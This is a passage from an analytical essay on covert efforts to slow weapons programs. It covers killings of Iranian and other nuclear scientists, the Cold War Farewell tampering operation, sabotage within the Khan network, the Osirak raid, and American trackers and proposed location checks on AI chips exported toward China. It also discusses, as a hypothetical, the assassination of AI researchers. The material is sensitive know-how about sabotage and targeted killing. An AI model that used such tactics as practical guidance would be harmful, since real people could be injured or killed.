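The targets in Iran were Iranians working in their own country for their government. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, draws on nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. In Paris in 1980, an unknown killer beat to death Yahya El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear program.

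William Tobey (2012), a former American nonproliferation official, collected the early Iranian cases in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and warned that the press reports were incomplete and probably wrong in places. The table adds the later cases.

| Date | Scientist | Role | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hassanpour | Physicist at the Isfahan uranium conversion plant | Gas poisoning, possibly an accident |
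| January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Physics professor | Bomb on a motorbike |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer | Bomb |
| November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi (survived) | Nuclear engineer | Bomb |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer whom Iran's nuclear chief later linked to the program | Shot by two gunmen |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Official at the Natanz enrichment plant | Bomb attached to his car |
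| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Leader of Iran's past nuclear weapons work | Remotely operated machine gun |
| June 2025 | At least 14 people, including Abbasi and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | Experts in physics and engineering | Killed during Israel's open attack on Iran |

The table is incomplete. Georgia Tech puts the number killed between 2007 and the June 2025 attack at ten. Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the attacks up to 2011, and all three denied it. Many people hold Israel responsible for Fakhrizadeh's death. In June 2025, by contrast, Israel killed the scientists while its aircraft were bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and it immediately claimed responsibility. The Israeli military called the killings "a significant blow to the regime's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction."

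Abbasi's career shows one way a failed attack can backfire. Within a year of the bombing that wounded him, he was running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and controlled much of what IAEA inspectors could see. In September 2011 he told the IAEA's member states that his dead colleagues' names and addresses had appeared in documents connected with UN and European sanctions, and he urged the IAEA to "clear its name" of helping the killers. Tobey notes that Abbasi offered no evidence for the accusation.

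### How killing might delay a program

The most direct effect of killing a weapons scientist is the loss of tacit knowledge, the things experienced people know but have never written down, such as why a design that looks sound on paper failed in an earlier test. A successor can read the reports but may have to repeat some of the failures. If the scientist is also a manager, as Fakhrizadeh was, the program loses someone who knew how its separate parts were meant to fit together.

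Fear could delay a program longer than the deaths could. Colleagues might resign, students might choose another field, and foreign suppliers might back out. In 1980, according to Georgia Tech, the Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, as a warning to Europeans working on Iraq's nuclear project. A frightened scientist might also change sides, as Krug offered to do after his capture. But Iranians could not simply quit and go home, as the Germans had done. Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, and his Stanford colleague Abbas Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's own government had subjected its scientists to intimidation and prison. A scientist who resigned after a colleague's murder might have come under suspicion.

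Guarding staff, moving their offices and looking for informers also take time away from physics. Tobey counts the extra security as a disadvantage for the attacker, because secrecy becomes a matter of life and death for everyone in the program and outsiders learn less about its progress. Export controls, negotiations and air strikes all depend on that information.

His main argument against the killings is that a nuclear weapons program involves hundreds of key people. He finds it hard to imagine a country with enough scientists to run one but too few to continue after losing several. He thinks the US Army could very likely have replaced General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have thousands more scientists. This comparison probably understates the effect of losing 14 people, since the attackers picked them for their importance. But importance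 is hard to judge from outside, as the Allies found in the Second World War.

In 1942 the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe proposed that the Allies kidnap Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. The proposal later became a plan to kill him. In December 1944 an American agent, the former baseball player Moe Berg, attended a Heisenberg lecture in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to shoot him if he heard that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest this and left Heisenberg alone. Germany was far from building a bomb, and Bethe said in 1993 that by 1944 the plan "made no sense". Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg, but they still overestimated his role in the German program. Tobey adds that an attacker has to guess whose skills the program will need next. In a mature program, those people may be engineers or the technicians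 who run the machines.

Killings can also reduce what inspectors learn. The IAEA needs to know who does what in a nuclear program and to speak to those people. A government can now argue that naming them puts their lives at risk, and Tobey thinks it might make this argument sincerely or as a pretext. Iran responded to Fakhrizadeh's death with a law in December 2020 that ordered more enrichment and less access for inspectors.

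Killing scientists also risks retaliation. In 2011 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that his country would not take revenge. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a motorcyclist attached a bomb to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi and wounded a diplomat's wife. The method closely resembled the one used to kill Ahmadi Roshan. Israel blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

### Evidence of delay

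Tobey concluded in 2012 that an attacker could at best hope to delay a program, and that even this was uncertain and hard to achieve. When the Bulletin republished his article after Fakhrizadeh's death, its editors cited a Washington Post report that the killing would have little effect on Iran's current nuclear program. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, by Albright and Faragasso, says only that the June 2025 deaths disrupted Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons "in the short term". Georgia Tech judges that killing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want the weapons more. None of these sources estimates the delay in months or years.

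It would be hard to estimate how much the killings delayed Iran's weapons work. Inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz, but Fakhrizadeh and several of the other scientists killed were important mainly for what they knew about weapons, and the IAEA never visited either headquarters of the organization that took over Iran's weapons research. The growth of Iran's enrichment after 2012 therefore shows that the killings did not stop enrichment, but it is weak evidence that they failed. Iran's weapon designers may have lost time that no outsider could see, or they may have lost very little, because Iran had already cut back its weapons work before the killings began.

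The effect of the June 2025 deaths is even harder to assess, because Israel was also destroying the program's buildings, including the plant that turned enriched uranium into metal, which Albright and Faragasso describe as a bottleneck in making a bomb. If Iran needed two years to rebuild its workshops and could train new experts in one year at the same time, the deaths would add nothing to the delay. If training took three years, they would add a year. The deaths could also slow the rebuilding if the people who knew how to design a new plant were among the dead. Without knowing these times, nobody can say how much of the setback came from the killings.

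### Moral and legal objections

Tobey argues that a nuclear scientist, unlike a terrorist, poses no immediate threat of violence and is presumably obeying the laws of his own country. Unless that country is at war, he is not obviously a legitimate military target. This objection applies to nearly all the killings of Iranian scientists before June 2025, because there was no open war then.

The objection still applies in wartime. The laws of war protect civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and designing a weapon that does not yet exist is very different from using one. A scientist who holds military rank, or whose office is inside a military site, has weaker protection. A physicist who runs a university, as Tehranchi did, is harder to class as a combatant, even if he worked for the weapons program in the past.

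The attacks, including the parcel bombs sent to Pilz's office, also hurt people who were not targets. Oren writes that the Mossad's explosives sometimes wounded secretaries or laboratory assistants.

Another objection is that killing scientists sets a precedent. Tobey writes that the world becomes more dangerous and less just if every state may kill foreigners who improve their country's weapons. A country with many weapons scientists has particular reason to worry, because its enemies can use the same argument to justify killing them. According to Georgia Tech, at least four countries have already attacked scientists: the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union.

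The case for killing weapons scientists rests on the size of the harm it might prevent. A government that expects a hostile neighbor to build a bomb and use it may decide that a few deaths are the smaller evil, especially if it thinks the alternative is an air war. Tobey predicts that such a government will override law and ethics, but he says this does not make the decision right. He expects a prudent state to consider killing only when it has solid evidence of a secret weapons program, faces an existential threat it cannot deter, and sees no credible chance of a diplomatic solution. Even then, the argument depends on the killings preventing harm, and the evidence that they do is thin. Hecker and Milani want the threats to stop, whoever is behind them.

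### Killing AI researchers

Delaney raises the same tactic for AI in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He lists six things China might do, from mildest to most severe, if it feared that the United States was about to build superintelligence alone. "Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" is third, after cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage of data centers and before missile strikes. Delaney does not recommend or defend assassination, and he thinks each step is much less likely than the milder ones before it.

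The argument from tacit knowledge applies partly to AI. A large training run depends on practical skill that published papers leave out, and relatively few people have led one. But those people move between competing companies and take their knowledge with them, so several teams are likely to have it. The model itself is a file and would survive their deaths. And if AI systems take over AI research, the development Delaney expects to alarm China most, the project will depend less and less on particular people.

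An attacker would also struggle to choose targets. Outsiders know the researchers who publish and give talks, but these may no longer be the people who make a training run work. An expert abroad could easily overrate a famous colleague, as happened with Heisenberg.

Killings could also damage the agreement that a standoff over AI would need. Delaney argues that a lasting balance between the United States and China depends on each being able to verify what the other is doing. Inspectors would probably need to interview researchers and know which projects they had worked on. After a series of murders, companies would have good reason to hide who their researchers are and what they work on, as Tobey warned about nuclear programs.

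The risk of escalation would also be high. Leading American AI researchers are mostly civilians employed by private companies, and any government would face intense pressure to respond to a string of murders on its soil. Delaney suggests that people who favor deterrence by sabotage should want data centers in remote places, where a rival could damage them with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. By that reasoning, assassination is among the worst options on his list. China's AI researchers would also become obvious targets for retaliation.

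The Egyptian case suggests that a state could try to hire a rival's researchers instead of killing them. Many AI researchers work outside their home countries and might accept a good offer to return. But West Germany was bidding against Egypt, which was running short of the currency it needed to pay its scientists. The leading AI companies pay far more than governments usually do, so a state would probably find them much harder to outbid.

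## Tampered and intercepted supplies, from Soviet imports to AI chips

Egypt hired its rocket engineers abroad, and most weapons programs also buy some of their equipment from other countries. A rival can interfere with those purchases without getting anyone inside the plant. It can refuse to sell the goods, seize them in transit, or alter them so that they fail after delivery. It can also let working goods through and follow them, using a tracking device or agents, to find out who is buying.

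Seizure keeps the goods from the buyer, but he also learns that someone knows about the purchase. Altered goods can do him more harm, because he may spend months installing them and then looking for the fault. Tracking gives the rival only information, and the buyer gets goods that work. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reprints a passage on this choice by George Tenet, who ran the CIA until 2004. Tenet wrote that an agency that finds a nuclear smuggling deal wants to act at once, but if it waits and follows the links, it can hope to remove the whole network. The buyer may get his weapon in the meantime.

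### The Farewell operation

In 1970 the Soviet Union reorganized its theft of Western technology under a new KGB unit, Directorate T, whose collecting arm was called Line X. Gus Weiss, an official on the US National Security Council staff, tells the story in *Duping the Soviets* (1996). In 1974, on the advice of a study Weiss had led, President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful American computers to communist countries. Soviet engineers then had to build their own or rely on Line X, which made secret purchases more important. A secret buyer is easier to cheat because he can't ask the manufacturer for help when a product fails.

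American officials sometimes caught these purchases. The Commerce Department once discovered that Line X had set up a dummy company to buy a single embargoed computer. Officials intercepted the shipping container and filled it with sandbags and a rude note. But American officials did not know how large the Soviet effort was until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated Line X's acquisitions, began spying for France. Vetrov, code-named Farewell, handed over about 4,000 documents that identified more than 200 Line X officers and listed what the Soviets still wanted. Line X had already obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Soviet officials had asked it to collect.

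In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply the items on the list, altered so that they would pass inspection but fail later. He thought the plan "would succeed even if compromised", because if the Soviets learned of it they would have to doubt everything Line X had collected. Casey agreed, and the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department ran the operation with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense. The defective plans and misleading information are the nearest Cold War equivalent of data poisoning, the corruption of material used to train an AI model.

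Weiss called the operation a great success that the Soviets never detected. But he was judging his own idea, and he gives no estimate of the delay. The Soviets may have been harder to fool than he believed. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran quoted in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, said his service checked its secret purchases thoroughly. If Soviet engineers found a bad chip and threw it away, the CIA might never have known.

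Vetrov's documents probably did more lasting damage through expulsions than through altered goods. The CIA warned NATO governments about Line X, and they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Line X's work in Europe collapsed. The expulsions also removed many of the buyers for altered goods, so the United States could not get the full benefit of both methods. Line X never obtained a design for a supercomputer, which the Soviet leadership especially wanted, and Soviet scientists could not build one themselves. Weiss gives some of the credit to the 1974 export rule.

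### The pipeline explosion

The operation became famous for a pipeline explosion that may not have happened. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, who had worked on the National Security Council staff in 1982, wrote that the CIA had planted faulty control software in a Siberian gas pipeline. The software supposedly worked normally for a while, then reset the pumps and valves and raised the pressure until the pipeline blew up. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported Reed's claim before the book came out. Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

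Little evidence supports this beyond Reed's memory. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) reports that the National Security Archive, which collects declassified American records, looked for government documents about the explosion and found none. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no software or explosion. He might have left these out because they were secret, but he was proud of the operation and described several of its other effects.

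Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, gave The Moscow Times a different explanation. He said a pipeline near Tobolsk did blow up that April. A government commission found that the builders had not put a bend in the pipe to absorb changes in temperature or weighted it down in the marsh. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose out of the ground, and at night it shrank, snapped and set off a second pipeline 12 meters away. The fire was huge, but nobody was hurt, and workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day. The lines supplied the city of Chelyabinsk, whereas Reed said the target was Soviet gas exports to Western Europe.

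Reed placed the explosion in the summer, but Pchelintsev had heard of no gas explosion in the region that year other than the one in April. Although he had reason to deny an American success, he was well placed to know. The April date also fits the sabotage story badly, because Weiss proposed the operation in January. That left about three months to write the software, get the KGB to steal it, and have Soviet engineers install it and run it for a while. The explosion is therefore poor evidence that altered software can destroy a large industrial plant. The later damage at Natanz is much better documented, though uncertainties remain.

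If Reed's story is true, the operation was also reckless. Matt Bivens, in his column *Farewell Dossier*, called it an act of war against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. The columnist William Safire had put the blast at three kilotons and written that it alarmed American officials who were watching for a nuclear exchange. Bivens asked whether anyone had considered that the Soviets might mistake the blast for a nuclear attack. He also pointed out that the plan could make the Soviets distrust stolen technology only if they worked out where the faulty technology came from, which means such an operation can't stay fully deniable.

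### The Khan network and the Tinners

A. Q. Khan supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea through a network of at least 50 key people in several countries. James Lawler, a former CIA officer who helped lead the effort against it, describes infiltration and technical sabotage in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*.

Some of the sabotage involved vacuum pumps. A centrifuge rotor has to spin in a near vacuum, so a bad pump can ruin the centrifuge. According to German and American press reports, seven pumps made by the German company Pfeiffer and sold to American national laboratories in 2000 ended up in Iran and Libya. The laboratories reportedly modified the pumps before they went on to the buyers. One reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai, according to *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*, a note by the Institute for Science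 and International Security.

Many accounts credit the Tinners with passing on the altered equipment. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1970s and brought his sons Urs and Marco into the business. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Urs said in a Swiss documentary that he had sabotaged enrichment equipment so that it would fail on first use, but he did not say which country it was for. ISIS says it does not know whether the family handled the pumps. It adds that people often exaggerated the Tinners' role, and that the family sometimes encouraged this because it might help them avoid prosecution.

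The dates are another reason for doubt. Friedrich told a Swiss court in 2012 about a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company, Big Black River Technologies, dated June 18, 2003. His answers suggested that the family began working with the CIA that year, about three years after the laboratories bought the pumps. Press reports said Urs had worked for the agency from 2000 or 2001, which would fit the date of the pump purchase better. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Urs did not contradict his father in court.

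The altered power supplies that blew up Iranian centrifuges in 2006 had a clearer result. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said publicly that 50 machines had exploded and that someone had manipulated the supplies. Iran was running only a few hundred centrifuges at the time, so it would have noticed the loss. But 50 was less than 1 percent of the centrifuges it had installed at Natanz by late 2009.

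Swiss prosecutors did much to expose the secret side of the operation. After they began investigating the Tinners in 2004, the Bush administration pressed Switzerland to go easy on the family. The Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 computer files, but copies turned up elsewhere, and the affair became a scandal. In 2012 the Tinners pleaded guilty to helping Libya's nuclear weapons program. The judges doubted that the family had worked for the CIA out of principle and thought money and fear of the consequences had mattered more. The Institute for Science and International Security judges that the clumsy American intervention exposed far more about the operation than a quiet plea would have, and tipped off Iran to the sabotaged equipment.

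A supply-chain operation is especially open to this kind of exposure because it needs commercial middlemen, who keep invoices, break local laws and may one day have to defend themselves in court. Albright and Rietz still think recruiting the Tinners was worthwhile, because it helped break up Khan's network. They recommend that senior law enforcement officials and diplomats, as well as intelligence officials, approve any covert operation that might break a friendly country's laws.

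### The seizure of the BBC China

By 2003 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had watched Khan's network for years. That fall they learned it was sending centrifuge parts to Libya. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), agents followed the crates from Malaysia to Dubai, where Khan's associates loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter that other ships tracked through the Suez Canal.

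A seizure would warn Khan, so President Bush and Tenet first turned to Pakistan. On September 25 Tenet showed President Pervez Musharraf blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets. The BBC China was then ordered to divert to Taranto in southern Italy. According to Tobey, the ship was diverted on October 3 with German and Italian consent. The authorities there removed five 40-foot containers that were labeled as used machine parts but held thousands of centrifuge components. According to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*, the cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars, and the ship had been less than two days from Libya.

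On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. American officials quickly linked the announcement to the seizure. But the seizure cannot have started the process, because Libya had approached the British in March 2003, offering to "clear the air" about its weapons. Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, then met British and American intelligence officers several times. In September Qaddafi said that he might accept "visits" by technical experts but objected to inspections.

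Tobey's chronology suggests that the seizure made it harder for Libya to keep telling half-truths in the talks. On October 7 a British officer told the Libyans about the ship and showed them evidence of an active enrichment program. They claimed that people who knew nothing of the talks had ordered the shipment before the talks began, but they agreed to a visit by American and British experts, starting October 19. Even then they concealed much of the nuclear program, and they revealed more only after the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave. In late November the two countries' intelligence services confronted them with further evidence. During a second visit in December, Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons program and weapon designs from Khan.

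American officials assessed the seizure's effect differently. The Arms Control Association reported that the State Department said it might have influenced Libya, while an intelligence official said it was not what brought about the decision. Bush and Vice President Cheney gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. In *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock place these claims in a wider debate about force and diplomacy. They point to secret talks that began late in the Clinton administration and ask how much Libya's politics and weak economy mattered.

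*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the negotiations, argues that Libya had believed American threats for years and still defied them. Qaddafi doubted that giving up the weapons would save him from punishment, so he needed reassurance. His officials held back anything that might anger the Americans until they learned that the Americans already knew it. Qaddafi hesitated after seeing Saddam Hussein's capture on television in December, and he agreed only after another call with the other side.

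In this explanation, the seizure mattered because it proved how much the two intelligence services knew. Losing the cargo probably mattered less, since Libya had money to buy more parts and its scientists had struggled to use the ones they had. But its leaders still thought they were a few years from a bomb, so the program was worth bargaining over. Secrecy also helped, because the public learned of the seizure only at the end of December, after the announcement, which let Qaddafi present disarmament as his own choice.

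Altered pumps and power supplies could only slow a program down, but the seizure helped end one as part of a negotiation. The target of that negotiation was already looking for a way out, while Iran was not when its power supplies blew up.

### Trackers in AI chip shipments

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. As with Soviet computers in the 1970s, the restrictions led to smuggling, and American investigators responded by tracking some of the goods. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments that they thought might end up in China illegally. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025) attributes Reuters' information to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing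 Nvidia and AMD chips. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes trackers hidden in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves.

The trackers were meant to help build criminal cases against smugglers. American investigators have used trackers like this for decades, though rarely with chips, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone changed how the chips worked. A tracker shows where a box has gone, but a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. Chinese resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspect smuggled servers for trackers. There is no public count of the smugglers caught this way, and a few prosecutions might not reduce China's supply much.

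### Location checks and remote off switches

On July 31, 2025, two weeks before the tracker story, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits, and the Trump administration had just allowed its sale again after banning it in April. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

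Nvidia denied it in a blog post in English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. His main argument was that hackers could find and use any secret control that a government demanded. This is a good reason for Nvidia not to build such a control, but it doesn't prove that none exists. A buyer can't easily confirm that either, because a modern chip has billions of transistors and runs software that only its manufacturer can change.

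A location check tests whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, it would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and the delay would be suspicious. A smuggler can slow the reply down but can't make it travel faster than light. The check doesn't disable the chip, whatever the result, so investigators have to decide what to do next.

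A remote off switch lets someone outside the data center stop an AI chip. The chip might shut down on command, or it might stop working unless its license is renewed every few months. Whoever controlled such a switch could sabotage a rival's AI project without entering the rival's country, whereas a location check is mainly a tool against smuggling.

The two differ, but a suspicious buyer has reason to worry about both. The manufacturer might later issue a software update that makes chips stop working when they fail a location check, which would turn the check into an off switch. The buyer therefore has to trust the future conduct of the manufacturer and of the government that can give it orders.

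American lawmakers have concentrated on tracking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sold abroad, and it obliged exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. It did not require a remote off switch, but it told the government to study further security mechanisms, which left room for the Chinese suspicion. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks, and in December Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software that would let customers monitor their chips, including their location. "Superintelligence Strategy," the paper that proposed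 MAIM, also supports security features in chips, though mainly to keep the chips from smugglers and terrorists.

### When buyers stop trusting foreign parts

In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought exploded in Lebanon and Syria, killing at least a dozen people and wounding more than 2,700. This was an Israeli supply-chain attack, though not one aimed at a weapons program. Such an attack gives other buyers reason to suspect their own equipment, and those who do may distrust every foreign part, inspect more of what they buy and try to make more of it themselves.

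Weiss wanted this reaction. The Soviet Union was buying illegally, so every working chip its engineers rejected out of suspicion was a gain for the United States. In Iran, too, leaving a working pump unused for fear of tampering would have helped the saboteurs. But buyers who learn to make their own parts become harder to sabotage and monitor. It is hard to say how far tampering pushed Iran to do this, because sanctions gave it the same incentive.

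Distrust has different consequences when the sale is legal. The Trump administration defended H20 sales partly by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If Chinese buyers fear an off switch, the United States loses sales and those developers become less dependent, whether or not the switch exists. Suspicion of tampering can also spread to everything the seller is still willing to sell, whereas a refusal to sell affects only the restricted goods.

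Security concerns may partly explain China's recent decisions to avoid some foreign chips. *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban* (2025), a Hoover Institution news digest, reports that in August 2025 Beijing urged companies to avoid the H20, and that the Xiluodu dam, one of the world's largest hydroelectric plants, stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns. In September the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that China had barred foreign AI chips from new data centers that received state money.

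But China also had commercial reasons to do all this. It has spent years trying to build its own chip industry, and orders that would have gone to Nvidia could go to Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. The H20 was a weakened chip, so it was easier to give up. And after the United States banned the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, even a Chinese company that was sure the chip was clean had good reason to avoid depending on it.

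Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, helps separate these motives. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. American rules published in January required the chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, which gave American agencies an easier opportunity to tamper with them than with the H20. If fear of tampering had been decisive, Beijing should have refused them outright. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials blocked the chips at first, but later in January it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for a few large internet companies. In late February Nvidia said it had earned nothing from these sales yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

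This hesitation looks more like bargaining and an attempt to protect Chinese manufacturers without depriving Chinese AI companies of computing power than a settled belief that the chips were booby-trapped. The companies that would have run the chips seem to have worried least. They kept trying to buy them, and smugglers kept finding customers for chips that the United States had banned.

The security concern may still be sincere where a failure would be most dangerous. If a domestic controller will do the job, a dam operator has little reason to risk a foreign one that someone abroad could switch off. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers could reflect the same caution, although Beijing can also order those buyers to support Chinese industry more easily than it can order others. The reports of trackers and the talk of off switches probably strengthened a policy that export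 controls had already given China good reason to pursue.

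## When sabotage gave way to air strikes: Iraq and Iran

Israel sabotaged the nuclear programs of both Iraq and Iran before it bombed them. It bombed Iraq's about two years after the first known explosion, and Iran's about 18 years after Stuxnet first reached Natanz. These two cases are the best available evidence on whether sabotage can replace an air strike or only comes before one.

### Iraq's French reactor

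In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller companion, together known as Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France did not supply it. Plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials along with enriched uranium, forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

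Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) lists what Israel did to slow the project. Israel filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers. In April 1979 its agents set off explosives at a French plant and damaged the two reactor cores before France could ship them. Reiter puts the plant near Toulouse, but most accounts place it in La Seyne-sur-Mer, a port near Toulon. After Yahya El-Meshad's murder in Paris in 1980, two Iraqi engineers working for the program died violently. Reiter thinks Israel may have been behind all three killings.

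Israel never relied on sabotage alone. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid, describes Israeli leaders putting diplomatic pressure on Iraq's suppliers while military planners prepared a strike. The explosion in France probably delayed Iraq by some months, but France went ahead with the contract and delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched fuel in 1980. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating.

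### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

Supporters of the raid argue that it kept Saddam from acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that Israel's strikes on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor delayed both programs for much longer than technical problems would have.

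Reiter doubts that Osirak could have supplied the plutonium for a bomb. The most compact design needs about 5 kilograms. Estimates of how much the reactor could make in a year were 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (the Iraqis), 4 (the French) and 8 (the Israelis). At those rates Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if the diversion went undetected. But French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and IAEA inspectors visited. Diverting enough plutonium for a single weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France controlled the fuel.

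In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the program's history. She found that the attack triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A USC Dornsife article quotes her describing the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized." In an op-ed quoted by the New Statesman, she wrote that by September 1981 Iraq had a clandestine program with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam.

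The new program was much bigger, growing from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and eventually put him in charge. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their plants, hide the heat the plants gave off, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

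Reiter writes that in December 1979, a year and a half before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, but Braut-Hegghammer finds that no real weapons program existed before the raid. Reiter relies on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people who knew or inspected the program accused of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's finding therefore seems safer to rely on, even though Saddam plainly wanted a bomb.

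The best argument for the raid, made by Jeremy Tamsett and discussed by Reiter, is that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which Iraq then failed to master. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times the Israeli estimate, but the switch did set Iraq back by years. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, and Jafar thought it would have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Even so, Iraq probably would not have moved faster without the raid, because the plutonium route depended on a reactor full of foreign technicians. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) adds that Iraq planned to use Osirak to learn skills it would need for a later reactor outside inspection. The raid removed that opportunity, but it also gave Saddam a reason to hurry.

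Israel bombed Iraq despite the earlier sabotage, and the bombing did not end the nuclear program. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed Iraq's defeat ended the enrichment effort. In another op-ed, Braut-Hegghammer writes that a government can use the time gained from an air strike for more strikes, containment or regime change. In Iraq, she writes, the strikes between 1991 and 2003 achieved little, containment crumbled and regime change was a disaster. Her view of containment seems too harsh, since the armies that invaded in 2003 found no active nuclear program.

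### Explosions at Natanz, 2020 and 2021

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions on Iran. Two years later, sabotage at Natanz resumed.

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, Iran. Albright and Faragasso attribute the explosion to Israel. That September Iran announced it would build a replacement inside the mountains nearby.

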